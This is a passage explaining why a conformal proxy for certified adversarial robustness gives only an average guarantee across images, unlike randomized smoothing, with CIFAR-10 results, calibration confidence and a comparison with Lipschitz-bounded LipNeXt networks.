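### Why an average is weaker for a single image

Smoothing limits the chance of a false certificate to δ for every image, whereas the proxy's guarantee is an average over images. If 5% of road signs were vulnerable and the proxy always approved them, the guarantee would still hold, but an attacker who chose one of those signs would succeed every time. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the attacker must not control which clean images the system receives, an assumption that fails when the attacker can choose which sign to tamper with.

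In their CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 0.12, about 6% of the images the proxy approved lacked a full certificate. For cats and deer, the figure was about 12%. Not all of these images are vulnerable, because smoothing also fails to certify some safe ones. When the researchers attacked images directly, the measured false-approval rate at this radius was 0.7%, well below the 5% limit.

Like the usual guarantee in conformal prediction, this one also averages over the calibration sets the tester could have drawn. With 500 independent images and a radius of 0.25, about 45% of calibration sets give a threshold that lets through more than the permitted 1.6%. To get a guarantee for the calibration actually performed, a tester can set the threshold above the score of every uncertified image in the set. By the zero-failure argument, 500 images then give more than 99.9% confidence that the 5% limit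 holds. The proxy would approve fewer images, and the limit would still apply to the population as a whole.

A supplier who can redesign the network can avoid this weakness by building in a Lipschitz limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite a certified accuracy of 41.2% for the largest *LipNeXt* model at a radius of 0.14, compared with 48.5% for their proxy on ResNet-50. The *LipNeXt* model needs only one run per image, and its guarantee for each certified image has no sampling error.
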